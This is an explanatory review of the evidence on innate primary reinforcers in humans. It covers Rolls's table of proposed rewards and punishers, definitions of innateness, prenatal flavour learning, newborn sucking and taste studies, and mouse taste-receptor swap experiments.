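# Innate primary reinforcers in humans: the candidates and the evidence that they are innate

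## What is a primary reinforcer, and which have been proposed for humans?

A primary reinforcer is something that rewards or punishes an animal without the animal having learned that it is good or bad, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn. Most of what adults pursue or avoid, from banknotes to the sound of a dentist's drill, is rewarding or punishing at least partly because of experience. This learning depends on primary reinforcers. For example, a sound can become frightening because it came before pain, which was already bad. Researchers broadly agree on a handful of primary reinforcers but disagree about many more candidates, including the sight of a snake, a smiling face and the approval of other people. How many there are, and how many of them develop without learning, bears on how much of human motivation genes determine in advance.

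The vocabulary comes from the study of operant conditioning, the learning of actions through their consequences, which B. F. Skinner made famous in the twentieth century. A reinforcer is a stimulus or event that changes how often an animal performs the action it depends on. If a rat presses a lever more often because pressing brings food, the food is a reinforcer. A reinforcer that an animal works to obtain is a reward, and one that it works to escape or avoid is a punisher. In *A Theory of Emotion, and its Application to Understanding the Neural Basis* (1990), the Oxford neuroscientist Edmund Rolls explains that an action also becomes less frequent when the reward that used to follow it stops coming, and more frequent when it ends or prevents a punisher. Rolls called punishers "negative reinforcers" in that paper, but many textbooks use "negative reinforcement" to mean the strengthening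 of an action by the removal of something unpleasant. The word "punisher" avoids this confusion.

Suppose a hungry child eats a peach for the first time. The sweet taste is a primary reinforcer because it is rewarding from the first mouthful, without any earlier experience of it. The sight of the peach, which meant nothing to the child before, now predicts the taste, so the child will reach for the next one. The sight has become a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus that rewards or punishes because of its association with another reinforcer. Rolls (2016), in *Motivation Explained*, describes this learning as very fast, sometimes taking a single trial, and quick to reverse. If the same object later tastes of salt, the child stops reaching for it. The child must still learn how to get peaches, and almost any action may work. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain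 Systems Are Related*, mentions picking fruit from a tree and paying for food in a shop.

Money is further removed from primary reinforcement, because its value to the child depends on what it buys. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* classes money as a secondary reward, along with the thumbs-up on Facebook, which stands for social appreciation. Unlike the sight of a peach, money gives access to many reinforcers, so a person who has just eaten still has a use for it. Behaviour analysts therefore call it a generalised reinforcer. The idea is plausible, but DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) described the empirical evidence for it as "surprisingly scant". In their own experiment, as Tan and Hackenberg (2015) recount it, pigeons could earn green tokens that bought food, red tokens that bought water and white tokens that bought either. *Acquisition of object-robbing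 and object/food-bartering behaviours* describes free-ranging long-tailed macaques that take objects and barter them for food, and it treats these tokens as secondary reinforcers with no value of their own.

Brain imaging is of limited help in distinguishing primary from secondary reinforcers. According to *A Multidimensional View*, expecting either kind of reward activates the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, with some additional activity specific to each kind. Activity in that shared region therefore does not show whether the person had to learn the reward's value.

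### Responding to a stimulus and working for it

A stimulus can strongly affect an animal without being a reinforcer, and this distinction matters for interpreting much of the evidence about infants and animals. For example, a painful touch to the hand makes the arm pull back through circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem. This is a reflex, a fixed response, and the lowest of the five levels of control that Rolls (2023) distinguishes in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*.

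If a tone regularly comes before pain, the tone alone will begin to change heart rate or make an animal freeze. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which the animal learns that one stimulus predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. In the textbook case, a dog salivates at a bell that comes before food, though salivating does not bring the food. Only instrumental learning shows that pain is a punisher. In instrumental learning, the animal discovers an action that stops the tone or prevents the pain, and performs it because of that outcome.

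The same event may do all of these things, and Pavlovian learning often contributes to instrumental learning. In an account of avoidance that Rolls takes from earlier psychologists, the animal first learns to fear the tone and then learns some action that ends it. If a barrier later blocks its escape, an animal that fears the tone can immediately try another way out, whereas one that had learned only to jump left at the tone would have to suffer more shocks first.

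Approaching food does not by itself show that the food is a reward, because some organisms move up a chemical gradient towards food by a built-in mechanism, called a taxis, that requires no goal. Rolls proposes testing whether the animal can learn opposite actions for the same stimulus. If a rat can learn to raise its tail for food, and can learn equally well to lower it, then a fixed connection between food and movement does not explain its behaviour, and the food is a reward in the full sense.

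Psychologists have used animals' facial reactions, which show acceptance of sweet solutions and rejection of bitter ones, as a measure of liking. Rolls objects that these reactions persist in animals whose behaviour is controlled only by the brainstem, so they may have little to do with what the animal would work for. He makes a similar objection to research on fear. On his reading of the evidence, damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can impair conditioned responses such as freezing while leaving most human emotional behaviour and feeling almost unchanged. An infant's grimace or a racing heart is therefore a reason to suspect a primary reinforcer, but it doesn't establish one.

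Habit can also keep an animal pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, because after long training the lever itself triggers the press. Experimenters check for this by devaluing the food, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill before the test. If the animal stops pressing at the next opportunity, the value of the food was controlling the action.

### Rolls's theory

Rolls built his list of primary reinforcers as part of a theory that defines emotions as states elicited when rewards and punishers arrive, end or fail to arrive. A pleasant touch brings happiness, and the end of pain brings relief. The loss of an expected reward brings anger if the person can do something about it and sadness if not. In his later papers, motivation is the state an animal is in while it is still working for the reward. The same genes can then serve both motivation and emotion, since whatever makes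 sweetness worth seeking also makes it pleasant to receive.

The evolutionary half of the theory concerns primary reinforcers. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2014) argues that it is more efficient for genes to specify goals and leave the actions to learning than to specify behaviour directly, by fixing which movement follows which stimulus. Specifying each response would take more genetic information and leave more room for error, and the responses would go out of date as environments changed. A gene that makes sweetness rewarding works equally well however an animal gets its food.

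Critics have disputed Rolls's account of emotions as states that reinforcers produce. *Emotion, representation, and consciousness* (2000), a commentary on his work, argues that reinforcement and causation alone cannot define emotion. *Neural behaviorism* (2000) argues that he neglected earlier evidence for distinct types of emotional tendency, each with its own basis in the brain. In *Emotion and decision-making explained* (2015), a reply to later commentators, Rolls defends his account on the grounds that experimenters can test rewards and punishers in animals, but not subjective feelings. Whether sweetness or novelty is a primary reinforcer does not depend on whether this account of emotion is correct.

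### The table of proposed primary reinforcers

Rolls has published his table several times with small changes. The version below condenses the one in *Motivation Explained* and keeps his grouping, which is by sense where possible.

| Group | Proposed rewards | Proposed punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Salt when the body lacks it; sweetness when it lacks energy; umami, the savoury taste of glutamate | Bitterness; sourness; tannic acid |
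| Odour | Pheromones, depending on hormonal state | The smell of putrefaction |
| Touch and temperature | Touch; grooming; washing; temperatures that help to keep the body at its normal heat | Pain; other temperatures |
| Sight | Smiles; youthfulness; beauty, such as symmetry; secondary sexual characteristics; blue sky, cover and open space; flowers | Snakes; threatening faces |
| Sound | Soothing voices | Warning calls; aggressive voices |
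| Reproduction | Courtship; sex; attachment between parents, and between parent and infant; guarding a mate; nest building; status and wealth; body size | An infant's crying, for its parents |
| Other | Novelty; sleep; play; exercise; moderate danger; control over one's actions; acceptance by a group and reputation; helping kin; helping others who reciprocate; reading other minds; solving intellectual problems; storing and collecting; home and territory; certain responses, such as pecking in chickens; breathing | Helping others who do not reciprocate |

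Several entries depend on the state of the body. Salt counts as a reward in salt deficiency and sweetness in energy deficiency, and a warm room may be pleasant or unpleasant depending on how hot a person already is. On this view, hunger and thirst are internal states that make the taste of food or water reinforcing. Genes would therefore have to specify a rule that relates salt's value to the body's need, because a fixed value would leave the animal seeking salt when it already had plenty.

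People who eat one food until they are full show this effect. Rolls reports that their ratings of its pleasantness fall to zero, while its flavour seems almost as intense as before and other foods usually remain appealing. In monkeys and humans, the brain appears to process pleasantness and flavour separately. The primary taste cortex represents what a taste is regardless of hunger. At the next stage, the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes, some neurons respond to food only when the animal is hungry. A stimulus's valence, meaning whether it is good or bad for the animal, can therefore change while the animal perceives the stimulus much as before.

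However, satisfying a need is not by itself very rewarding. A drop of food in the mouth is a powerful reward, but food placed directly in the stomach reduces hunger and rewards very little. Animals also eat saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. Rolls treats this as a case in which a genetically specified reward misfires, and it is evidence that the reinforcer is the taste itself, which in nature usually comes with calories.

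Rolls does not list a separate primary reinforcer for every bodily need or social situation. An animal short of a particular vitamin may have no inborn taste for foods that contain it, but it can learn to prefer the flavour of one that it ate before feeling better. He suspects that many social rewards similarly acquire their value from a few general ones, such as acceptance, approval, greeting, facial expression and pleasant touch. Even so, he puts the number of primary reinforcers at about 100, and the 2023 paper adds that different genes specify each one. The 2016 table has 48 lines, some of which cover more than one stimulus, but the figure of 100 is clearly an estimate rather than a count, and its accuracy is a separate question.

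The table is also tentative and not limited to humans. Rolls introduces it as a list of what may be primary reinforcers "in at least some species", expects readers to add to it, and concedes that some entries may be secondary. Pecking for grain is not part of human nature, and nest building may not be either. When two commentators proposed a set of core human values that included achievement, power, security and tradition, Rolls replied that these were reinforcers and probably either useful extensions to his table or examples of what was already in it, though he urged care about why they are reinforcing. Things can become reinforcers through learning, as money does, so the fact that a value motivates people does not show that it is a primary reinforcer.

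For most entries, Rolls's table gives an evolutionary reason rather than an experiment. It suggests, with a question mark, that flowers may be rewarding because they indicate fruit later in the season. Reading other minds and solving intellectual problems are said to be rewarding because practice in them "might be adaptive". For storing things, the table gives food as an example. It cites only one study, on tannic acid, to support a remark about which sense detects the substance. Rolls's books do discuss evidence for some of the entries, with whole chapters on food and sex, but the table does not separate entries that experimenters can test in newborns, such as bitterness, from entries such as blue sky.

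Biologists have rigorous ways to test whether a trait is adaptive, as Rolls says in reply to the standard charge that such reasoning produces "just-so stories", but these tests don't show whether the trait is innate. Suppose that a liking for flowers helped human ancestors to find fruit. A person who had seen blossom turn into fruit a few times could learn to like flowers by associating them with the taste of the fruit, and would gain the same advantage. The taste would then be the only primary reinforcer involved. The entries in the table are best read as hypotheses, because the adaptive reasons beside them mostly fail to distinguish an inborn value from one that people would readily learn.

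## What would show that a reinforcer is innate?

Researchers need a definition of "innate" to find out whether people are born liking flowers or learn to like them by associating them with fruit, but they have used the word for several different properties. In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson (2006) examined 26 definitions and found problems with all of them. Five of the ideas they discuss matter most for reinforcers: that an innate trait is present at birth, universal, unlearned, protected against disturbances during development, or impossible to explain in psychological terms.

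### What "innate" can mean

Whether a reinforcer is present at birth does not show whether it is innate, although that is what "innate" means in everyday use. Fetuses can learn, so a newborn's preference may come from experience. Many traits that people regard as innate also appear much later. Infants begin to smile reliably in the fifth or sixth week, and much sexual behaviour appears only in adulthood, so a sexual reward could be innate even though no infant responds to it.

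A trait that all normal people share, which is often what evolutionary psychologists mean by "human nature", may still be learned. In many species of bird, every normal adult sings the same song because it has heard other adults sing it. Rare traits can also be innate in the ordinary sense. Phenylketonuria, a disorder caused by a genetic mutation, is rare, but most people would call it innate.

Defining "innate" as "unlearned" solves the problem with the birds, but it also counts as innate some traits that the environment determines in other ways. In some turtles, eggs above about 30°C develop into females and cooler eggs into males, so the temperature of the nest determines sex without any learning. Scientists also disagree about what learning is. Some features of the brain count as learned if learning is any change that perception causes in the nervous system, but not if learning means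 testing hypotheses.

The biologist C. H. Waddington called development "canalised" when it reaches the same result despite variation in conditions. The philosopher André Ariew proposed this as the scientific meaning of innateness. But every trait withstands some variations and not others. Human limbs, for example, develop normally however much television the mother watches, but not if she takes thalidomide. Mameli and Bateson therefore restrict the term to traits whose development is protected against particular disturbances by an evolved mechanism. Even then, some learned traits may qualify. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that people's ability to classify plants and animals is canalised, although they learn it from their culture.

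Another philosopher, Richard Samuels, calls a trait innate if it is psychologically primitive and results from normal development. A trait is psychologically primitive if psychology could never explain how a person came to have it, even though biology might. Without the condition about normal development, the lasting changes in emotion and thought that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can cause would count as innate, because psychology doesn't explain them either. Mameli and Bateson object that Samuels gives no account of normal development. They also doubt there is a clear boundary between psychological and biological explanation. Some songbirds must hear their own species' song to sing it, while others will sing it after hearing any song. Whether the second kind of experience counts as psychological seems to depend on the conventions of different disciplines.

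A skill can be both learned and an adaptation. Ospreys, for example, take a long time to learn to catch fish at the water's surface, but natural selection may have favoured genes that make them better at learning this or keener to try.

Mameli and Bateson scored nine traits on eight of the more useful properties. Only grooming in rats clearly had all eight, and only the human belief that the Earth is round clearly had none. They cite the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who had also warned against treating these properties as equivalent. Nine examples, some chosen to cause trouble for definitions, cannot show how often the properties occur apart in nature. Mameli and Bateson accept that they may usually occur together, in which case "innate" could be a useful name for the cluster. But no one had done the survey that would settle this, so, for example, evidence that a reward is universal should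 not count as evidence that it is unlearned.

The most useful working definition is that a reinforcer is innate if, in normal development, its value arises without learning from that stimulus or from things that have accompanied it. An innate reinforcer may still need food, oxygen and a healthy brain to develop, may appear late, and may change with experience. *Irretrievably confused?* (2009) defends a related definition, in which a trait is innate if the environment does not induce it, relative to a set of alternatives that depends on the context.

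The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that mallard ducklings recognise the adult call of their species better if they have heard their own, rather different, calls inside the egg. Their response to the adult call is innate on the working definition, because they did not learn it from adult calls, but experience still played a part. A claim of innateness is therefore clearer when it specifies which experience the animal did not need.

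### What newborns have already learned

Newborns are the obvious people to test, since they have had almost no time to learn from life outside the womb. A day-old infant who likes a smell can't have learned to like it from eating solid food or watching other people, but may have learned to like it before birth. Ustun, Reissland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Flavor Sensing in Utero and Emerging Discriminative Behaviors in the Human Fetus* that fetuses can detect tastes from about 14 weeks of gestation and smells from about 24 weeks, and that the amniotic fluid carries aromas from the mother's food.

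Several experimenters have used the mother's diet to test whether fetuses learn from these flavours. Benoist Schaal and colleagues (2000) studied women who ate anise-flavoured sweets during the last two weeks of pregnancy. In the first four days after birth, their infants were more attracted to the smell of anise than infants whose mothers had not eaten the sweets. Julie Mennella and colleagues (2001) studied women who drank carrot juice in the last three months of pregnancy. At five to six months, their infants made fewer negative faces at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain cereal. The infants in Schaal's study had little time to learn the preference after birth, and Mennella's results suggest that the effect can last for months.

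Ustun and colleagues looked for reactions before birth. They randomly assigned pregnant women to swallow a capsule containing about 400 milligrams of powdered carrot or kale, which is more bitter. The capsule dissolved in the small intestine, so the women did not taste it. At 32 and 36 weeks of pregnancy, the researchers began filming the fetus's face with ultrasound about 20 minutes after the woman swallowed the capsule. They analysed 35 fetuses in the carrot group, 34 in the kale group and 30 controls whose mothers took no capsule. Coders who did not know which group each fetus was in recorded 17 facial movements frame by frame and counted the combinations that resemble laughing or crying.

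At 32 weeks, "cry faces" occurred 0.71 times per minute in the kale group, 0.24 in the control group and 0.18 in the carrot group. "Laughter faces" occurred 0.48 times per minute in the carrot group, 0.19 in the control group and 0.05 in the kale group. The pattern was similar at 36 weeks.

The comparison between carrot and kale is stronger than the comparison with the controls, because the women were randomly assigned to a capsule, whereas the control scans came from an archive. Nobody measured the flavours in the amniotic fluid. Readers could also infer more from the names of the faces than the researchers claim, since raising the corners of the lips is enough to count as a laughter face, and Ustun and colleagues say that it is not yet possible to tell whether a fetus finds a flavour pleasant or unpleasant. The results are good evidence that fetuses distinguish the two flavours, but weaker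 evidence of an innate dislike of kale, because a fetus of 32 weeks may already have been tasting amniotic fluid for about 18 weeks.

The follow-up, *Flavor learning and memory in utero* (Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues, 2025), shows how much experience can matter. The researchers asked women from the same study to keep taking their capsules after the 36-week scan, at least four times a week for three weeks. About three weeks after birth, they held kale-scented, carrot-scented or plain water swabs near the infants. The pandemic had reduced the sample to 32 infants, 14 in the kale group and 18 in the carrot group.

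Infants in each group reacted more positively to the smell they had been exposed to before birth. The kale group made 0.94 cry faces per minute in response to carrot and 0.19 in response to kale. The carrot group made 1.32 per minute in response to kale and about zero in response to carrot. Both groups made more laughter faces in response to the familiar smell. In the kale group, the rate of laughter faces in response to kale rose from 0.02 per minute at 32 weeks of gestation to 0.94 after birth.

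The experiment had no unexposed group, so some of the change between the womb and the test may have come from growing older. But age cannot easily explain why the two groups reacted in opposite ways, since they were tested at the same age. The infants only smelled the vegetables, so the experiment does not show that they had come to like a bitter taste. It does show that negative facial expressions can be misleading. Infants in the kale group grimaced at carrot, presumably because it was unfamiliar, and an experimenter unaware of their mothers' diets might have concluded that humans innately dislike carrots.

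Fetuses also learn sounds. Silvestri (2025) describes evidence that short melodies heard before birth slow a newborn's heart rate, an effect that lasts at least six weeks. Newborns may also prefer their mother's voice because they learned it before birth.

Preferences acquired before birth complicate the division between primary and secondary reinforcers. Suppose an infant would work for the smell of kale simply because it is familiar from the womb. If the smell did not gain its value from another reinforcer, it is not a secondary reinforcer, but it is not innate either. Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling the mother's diet, or by testing stimuli the fetus is unlikely to have encountered, such as the sight of a face.

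### Why reinforcement is hard to test at birth

Newborns cannot press levers or reach accurately to obtain a reward, but they can suck, and experimenters have used sucking as the response since the 1960s.

In the high-amplitude sucking method, the infant sucks on a pacifier connected to a pressure sensor. The experimenter first records how hard the infant sucks without reward to set a threshold. From then on, every suck above the threshold, or every short burst of such sucks, plays a sound. If the sound is rewarding and the infant has learned that sucking hard produces it, the infant should suck hard more often. In another version, two sounds are available in alternate minutes, and the experimenter compares how much the infant sucks for each.

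The main difficulty is that a sound may make an infant suck more by exciting it, even if the infant has not learned that sucking produces the sound. Experimenters therefore need a comparison group that hears the sounds regardless of how it sucks. In *High-amplitude sucking and newborns*, Floccia, Christophe and Bertoncini (1997) tested whether it mattered that sucking produced the sounds. In their first experiment, newborns whose sucking produced speech sounds did not suck significantly more than newborns who heard nothing, although researchers had reported such an effect in two-month-olds.

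Floccia and colleagues had more success in later experiments. When they changed the sound partway through, sucking could increase in newborns who controlled the sounds, but not in newborns who heard them regardless of their sucking. In a third experiment, varying the speech sounds reinforced sucking. They concluded that newborns do learn from the consequences of their sucking. These results suggest that the method can detect reinforcement at birth, but that a newborn's failure to suck harder for a sound is poor evidence that the sound has no value.

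In *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015) gave 36 newborns the chance to hear the word "baby" in either their mother's voice or a stranger's. The infants averaged 28.7 strong sucks per minute for the mother and 27.0 for the stranger, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier brain recordings had shown that newborns can tell the two voices apart from a sample this short. Brain recordings can therefore show that an infant distinguishes two stimuli without showing that either is a reward the infant would work for.

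Moon and colleagues excluded a third of the infants they tested, mostly because of drowsiness, and describe this rate as typical or even low for the method. Older infants are easier to test, but they have had more time to learn.

### Deprivation, culture, other species and genes

A more direct way to find out whether an animal needs a particular experience is to raise it without that experience. Early ethologists, biologists who studied animal behaviour as a product of evolution, relied heavily on these deprivation experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). For example, they might raise a songbird without letting it hear other members of its species, and call its species' song innate if the bird sang it the following spring.

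The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that the experiment shows only that the bird did not need the experience it missed. The bird still heard its own voice, as Gottlieb's ducklings did. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, came to agree. The objection limits what a deprivation experiment can show, but the narrower conclusion suits the working definition, because an animal that works to get away from a snake without ever having met one has not learned this from snakes.

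A negative result is harder to interpret, because isolation may damage an animal in ways unrelated to the missing experience. Experimenters also can't ethically isolate children, so they must rely on natural deprivation, such as blindness from birth, or on things a child happens not to have encountered.

If people with very different diets, religions and customs all find something rewarding, the customs of any one society can't explain why. But people could still have learned to find it rewarding from experiences that all societies share. Mameli and Bateson point out that children everywhere learn that water is a liquid by coming across it. Similarly, every surviving infant has been fed by somebody, so people everywhere could learn to value company by associating it with food. Differences between cultures don't settle whether a reinforcer is innate either, because people can learn to enjoy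 something that they disliked at birth.

If monkeys or rats share a human preference, human culture is unlikely to be its only source, and humans and these animals may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Researchers can also do experiments on other species that would be impossible in people. However, related animals often have similar experiences as well as similar genes. Researchers have found that rats, sheep, pigs and dogs learn flavours before birth, so a flavour preference that these animals share with human infants may have been learned in the womb in each species. Two species can also develop the same behaviour in different ways, as songbirds do.

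Studies of knockouts (animals in which researchers have disabled a chosen gene) and of people with unusual genetic variants can identify part of the mechanism behind a reward. The most informative result would be an animal that still detects the stimulus and still works for other rewards, but no longer works for this one. If the animal can no longer detect the stimulus, the gene may have nothing specific to do with value. For example, a mutation that causes blindness stops the sight of a banknote from being rewarding, even though the value of banknotes is learned. Disabling a taste receptor raises the same problem, because the animal may no longer be able to detect the taste.

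Genes also affect learning, as the osprey example shows, so a genetic difference in how much animals want something does not prove that the value is unlearned. A knockout that has no effect is also inconclusive, because development may compensate for the loss of that gene. The effects of a mutation can also depend on the environment. For example, a suitable diet prevents the symptoms of phenylketonuria.

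Heritability is an even less direct guide. In its broad sense, it is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic variation:

H² = V_G / V_P

Here V_G is the variance due to genes and V_P is the total variance. If everyone liked sugar equally, there would be no variation to explain, so heritability couldn't show whether the liking was innate. A trait that everyone learns can also be highly heritable if genes account for most of the differences in how well people learn it.

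### Four questions for each candidate

These methods have different weaknesses, so the case for a candidate is stronger when several methods support it. Four questions help clarify what the evidence for each candidate can support.

1. Does it act before relevant experience? This is the closest test of the working definition. For smells, tastes and sounds, "before" has to include the months in the womb.

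2. Does it reinforce, or only trigger a response? The best evidence is that an infant or animal learns a new action to obtain the stimulus or to escape it.

3. Is it widespread among human cultures and related species? If so, local custom is an unlikely explanation, although experiences that everyone shares remain possible. An innate reinforcer could also be rare, or limited to one sex or stage of life.

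4. Is there an identified gene or circuit? A known pathway from the stimulus to its value makes a claim of innateness much more specific. Where nobody has found one, the reinforcer may still be innate, but the case has to rest on behaviour.

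## Are sweet and bitter tastes innately rewarding and punishing?

Sweetness and bitterness are among the easiest candidates to study in newborns, because an experimenter can put a drop of liquid on an infant's tongue and film the reaction. Biologists also know a great deal about the genes and nerve pathways behind both tastes. Sweet foods usually contain calories and many poisons taste bitter, so there is an obvious evolutionary reason to like sweetness and dislike bitterness. But an infant could also learn from feeding that sweet things relieve hunger, so the evolutionary reason alone does not show that these reactions are innate.

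### How newborns react to tastes

Jacob Steiner was one of the first researchers to describe newborns' reactions to tastes systematically. *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance* (Forestell and Mennella, 2017) reviews his studies, in which he placed half a millilitre of solution on each infant's tongue. Strong sugar water (0.73 M sucrose, about 250 grams per litre) relaxed the infants' faces and made them suck and smile. Quinine, the bitter substance in tonic water, made them gape. Citric acid, which makes lemons sour, made them squint and purse their lips.

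Ganchrow and colleagues (1983), in *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities*, filmed 23 newborns as they tasted different liquids. People scored the recordings without knowing which liquid each infant had received, which reduced the risk that they would see the expressions they expected. The liquids were distilled water, sucrose (0.1 and 1.0 M), and two bitter substances, urea (0.15 and 0.25 M) and quinine (0.0001 M). Some facial movements occurred with every liquid, including water. Others consistently accompanied one taste and became more common as the solution became stronger.

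Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster coded newborns' facial expressions by the movements of individual muscles. They confirmed that newborns gape at quinine and purse their lips at citric acid, but found the reaction to sugar more complicated than Steiner had reported. They saw no smiles, and the infants briefly wrinkled their noses or raised their cheeks before relaxing and sucking.

The experiments with carrot and kale showed that newborns may grimace at a flavour because they were not exposed to it in the womb. But unfamiliarity cannot easily explain their reactions to basic tastes, because newborns respond to sour and bitter solutions with different movements, and Rosenstein and Oster found that very salty water produced no distinctive expression.

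Steiner and his colleagues saw similar reactions in other primates and a wide range of other animals, which suggests that parts of the reaction evolved early in vertebrate history. Human customs are therefore an unlikely explanation. However, all young mammals drink milk, which contains sugar, so the comparison does not rule out that each animal learns to like sweetness from its first meals.

### Why a facial expression is not enough

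Steiner also tested infants with anencephaly, a defect in which the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, fails to develop. These infants made much the same facial expressions as healthy infants in response to sweet, sour, bitter and umami solutions. The hindbrain, which includes most of the brainstem, can therefore produce these expressions without the cerebral cortex.

This is good evidence that the expressions are innate, because infants with so little of the brain have few ways to learn them. It also makes the expressions weaker evidence of reward and punishment, as Rolls argued about animals' facial reactions, because an infant who gapes at quinine might not learn to do anything to avoid it. Forestell and Mennella suggest that the expressions help infants tell their caregivers about food, and such a signal could be useful whether or not the taste is also a punisher.

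How much infants drink is more informative than their facial expressions. Newborns drink more of a sugar solution than of water, whether the sugar is sucrose, glucose, fructose or lactose (the sugar in milk), which agrees with their facial reactions to sweetness. The two measures disagree for bitterness. Newborns gape more strongly as the concentration of urea rises, but in another experiment they drank about as much of a weak sugar solution with urea in it as without. Infants begin to reject urea at about two weeks of age. Forestell and Mennella suggest that the ability to regulate intake matures after birth. If so, newborns may detect and react to bitterness before they can adjust how much they drink in response.

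Even drinking is an imperfect test of reward, because sweetness, like the sounds in the sucking experiments, could stimulate sucking directly.

### Evidence that sugar reinforces

In *Classical conditioning in newborn humans 2-48 hours of age*, Blass, Ganchrow and Steiner (1984) tested whether newborns would learn that a touch predicted sugar. On each of 18 trials, an experimenter gently stroked an infant's forehead for 10 seconds and immediately gave the infant 0.2 millilitres of 12.5% sucrose solution through a pipette. One control group received the sugar 10, 20 or 30 seconds after the stroking ended, so the touch did not reliably predict when the sugar would come. A second control group received the sugar without any stroking. The experimenters then stroked every infant's forehead nine times without giving sugar.

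During the stroking, infants who had reliably received sugar just after the touch turned their heads and sucked much more than those in the first control group. These responses faded once the sugar stopped. Seven of the eight infants in the main group also cried during this final stage, compared with one of the 16 controls.

The experiment shows Pavlovian conditioning within two days of birth, but it does not show that the infants would work for sugar. They received it whatever they did, and sucking at a touch that predicts sugar resembles a dog salivating at a bell. The crying is harder to explain as a reflex transferred from the sugar to the touch, since sugar does not make infants cry. Most likely, the infants expected the sugar and found its absence unpleasant, as the loss of an expected reward should be. They swallowed less than half a gram of sugar over the whole experiment, so the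 taste probably mattered more than the calories.

An older experiment came closer to testing instrumental learning. In *Conditioned head-turning in human newborns* (1966), Einar Siqueland and Lewis Lipsitt gave newborns a sugar solution when they turned their heads towards a touch on the cheek, and the infants began to turn more often. Newborns already tend to turn this way, so the sugar only strengthened an existing movement. But it still acted as a reinforcer, because the increase depended on what followed the movement.

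A 24% sucrose solution also reduces infants' pain during procedures such as immunisations, according to Crandall, Loch and colleagues (2025) in *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*. They attribute the effect to the brain's own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine and contribute to the pleasure of eating. But a substance could reduce pain without rewarding an action.

Clearer evidence of working for food comes from older infants. Crandall and colleagues describe a task in which infants of nine months or more press a button to earn a preferred food or another reward, such as time with a toy. Because pressing a button is an arbitrary action, the task shows that food reinforces infants' actions. However, a nine-month-old has eaten hundreds of meals and may prefer a food for its smell, its texture or past experience with it, as well as its taste, so the task can't isolate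 an unlearned value of sweetness.

### Taste cells and the receptor swap

Genetic experiments on mice let researchers study a taste's value separately from its detection. Some receptor cells in the tongue's taste buds carry the sweet receptor, made of the proteins T1R2 and T1R3. Others carry the umami receptor, made of T1R1 and T1R3, and others carry bitter receptors, a family of about 30 proteins called T2Rs. Each protein has its own gene, so researchers can disable that gene or make a different kind of cell produce the protein.

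Mice without T1R2 or T1R3 lose their attraction to sweeteners, and mice without T1R1 or T1R3 lose their attraction to monosodium glutamate (MSG), the standard umami substance, as *A Dynamic Mass Redistribution Assay for the Human Sweet Taste Receptor* notes. However, according to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, mice lacking one half of the sweet receptor still respond slightly to very concentrated sugar, though not to calorie-free sweeteners. In one strain without T1R3, a taste nerve responded normally to glucose. Taste cells may therefore have a second, minor way of detecting sugars that provide energy.

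Cats are a natural example of such a knockout. Xia Li and colleagues reported in 2005 that mutations have disabled the cat's gene for T1R2, which explains why cats are indifferent to sugar. *The sweet taste quality is linked to a cluster of taste fibers* reports that a chemical, lactisole, has a similar effect in long-tailed macaques, reducing both their preference for sweet things and the response of the nerve fibres that sweetness excites most.

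These results show that animals need the sweet receptor to detect most sweet substances. They do not show why detecting a sweet substance is rewarding, because an animal that could not detect it would stop responding to it whether its value was innate or learned. The same limitation applies to a result on bitterness. In *The receptors and coding logic for bitter taste*, Mueller, Hoon and colleagues (2005) disabled the mouse gene for a single bitter receptor, T2R5, which detects the poison cycloheximide. The mice did not avoid cycloheximide even at concentrations far above those that strongly repel normal mice, but they still avoided other bitter substances and responded normally to sweet, umami, sour and salty ones.

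Researchers studied what gives a taste its value by putting receptors into taste cells that do not normally have them. They first used a modified opioid receptor that responds to spiradoline, a synthetic drug that normal mice cannot taste. Mice with the receptor in their sweet cells were strongly attracted to the drug. Mueller and colleagues then put the same kind of receptor into bitter cells, and those mice avoided the drug. Because the two groups responded in opposite ways to the same drug, its effects after swallowing cannot explain both results.

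Some chemicals called beta-glucopyranosides taste bitter to people, but mice are largely indifferent to them. When Mueller and colleagues put the human receptor for these chemicals into the bitter-sensing cells of mice, the mice avoided the chemicals at about the concentrations that people find bitter. When they put the receptor into sweet-sensing cells instead, the mice were strongly attracted to the same chemicals.

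The receptor swap shows that a chemical's value to a mouse depends on which kind of cell it activates, and therefore on the nerve pathway that cell connects to, rather than on the chemical itself or the receptor that detects it. A cell with the right receptors and connections can do its job without any information about whether a substance is nutritious or poisonous.

Mueller and colleagues found that individual bitter cells carry many different bitter receptors. Genes can therefore make a wide variety of chemicals aversive by specifying a single kind of connection. When a receptor for a new poison evolves, the brain does not need a new rule for avoiding it. However, an animal may be unable to tell one bitter substance from another.

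However, the swap does not prove that the pathway's value is unlearned. Mice drink milk before they are tested, so they might have learned that activity in their sweet cells comes before nourishment. They could then be attracted to spiradoline because it activates the same cells. Ruling out learning requires an animal whose sweet pathway has been inactive until the test.

Mueller and colleagues did such an experiment for bitterness. They started with mice that could not taste sweet, umami or bitter because they lacked PLCβ2, a molecule that the cells for all three tastes need for signalling. They then restored PLCβ2 in the bitter cells alone. In one line of mice, a drug in the food switched the restored gene on, and the researchers first gave the drug when the mice were adults, three days before testing. The mice avoided a wide range of bitter chemicals as strongly as normal mice did.

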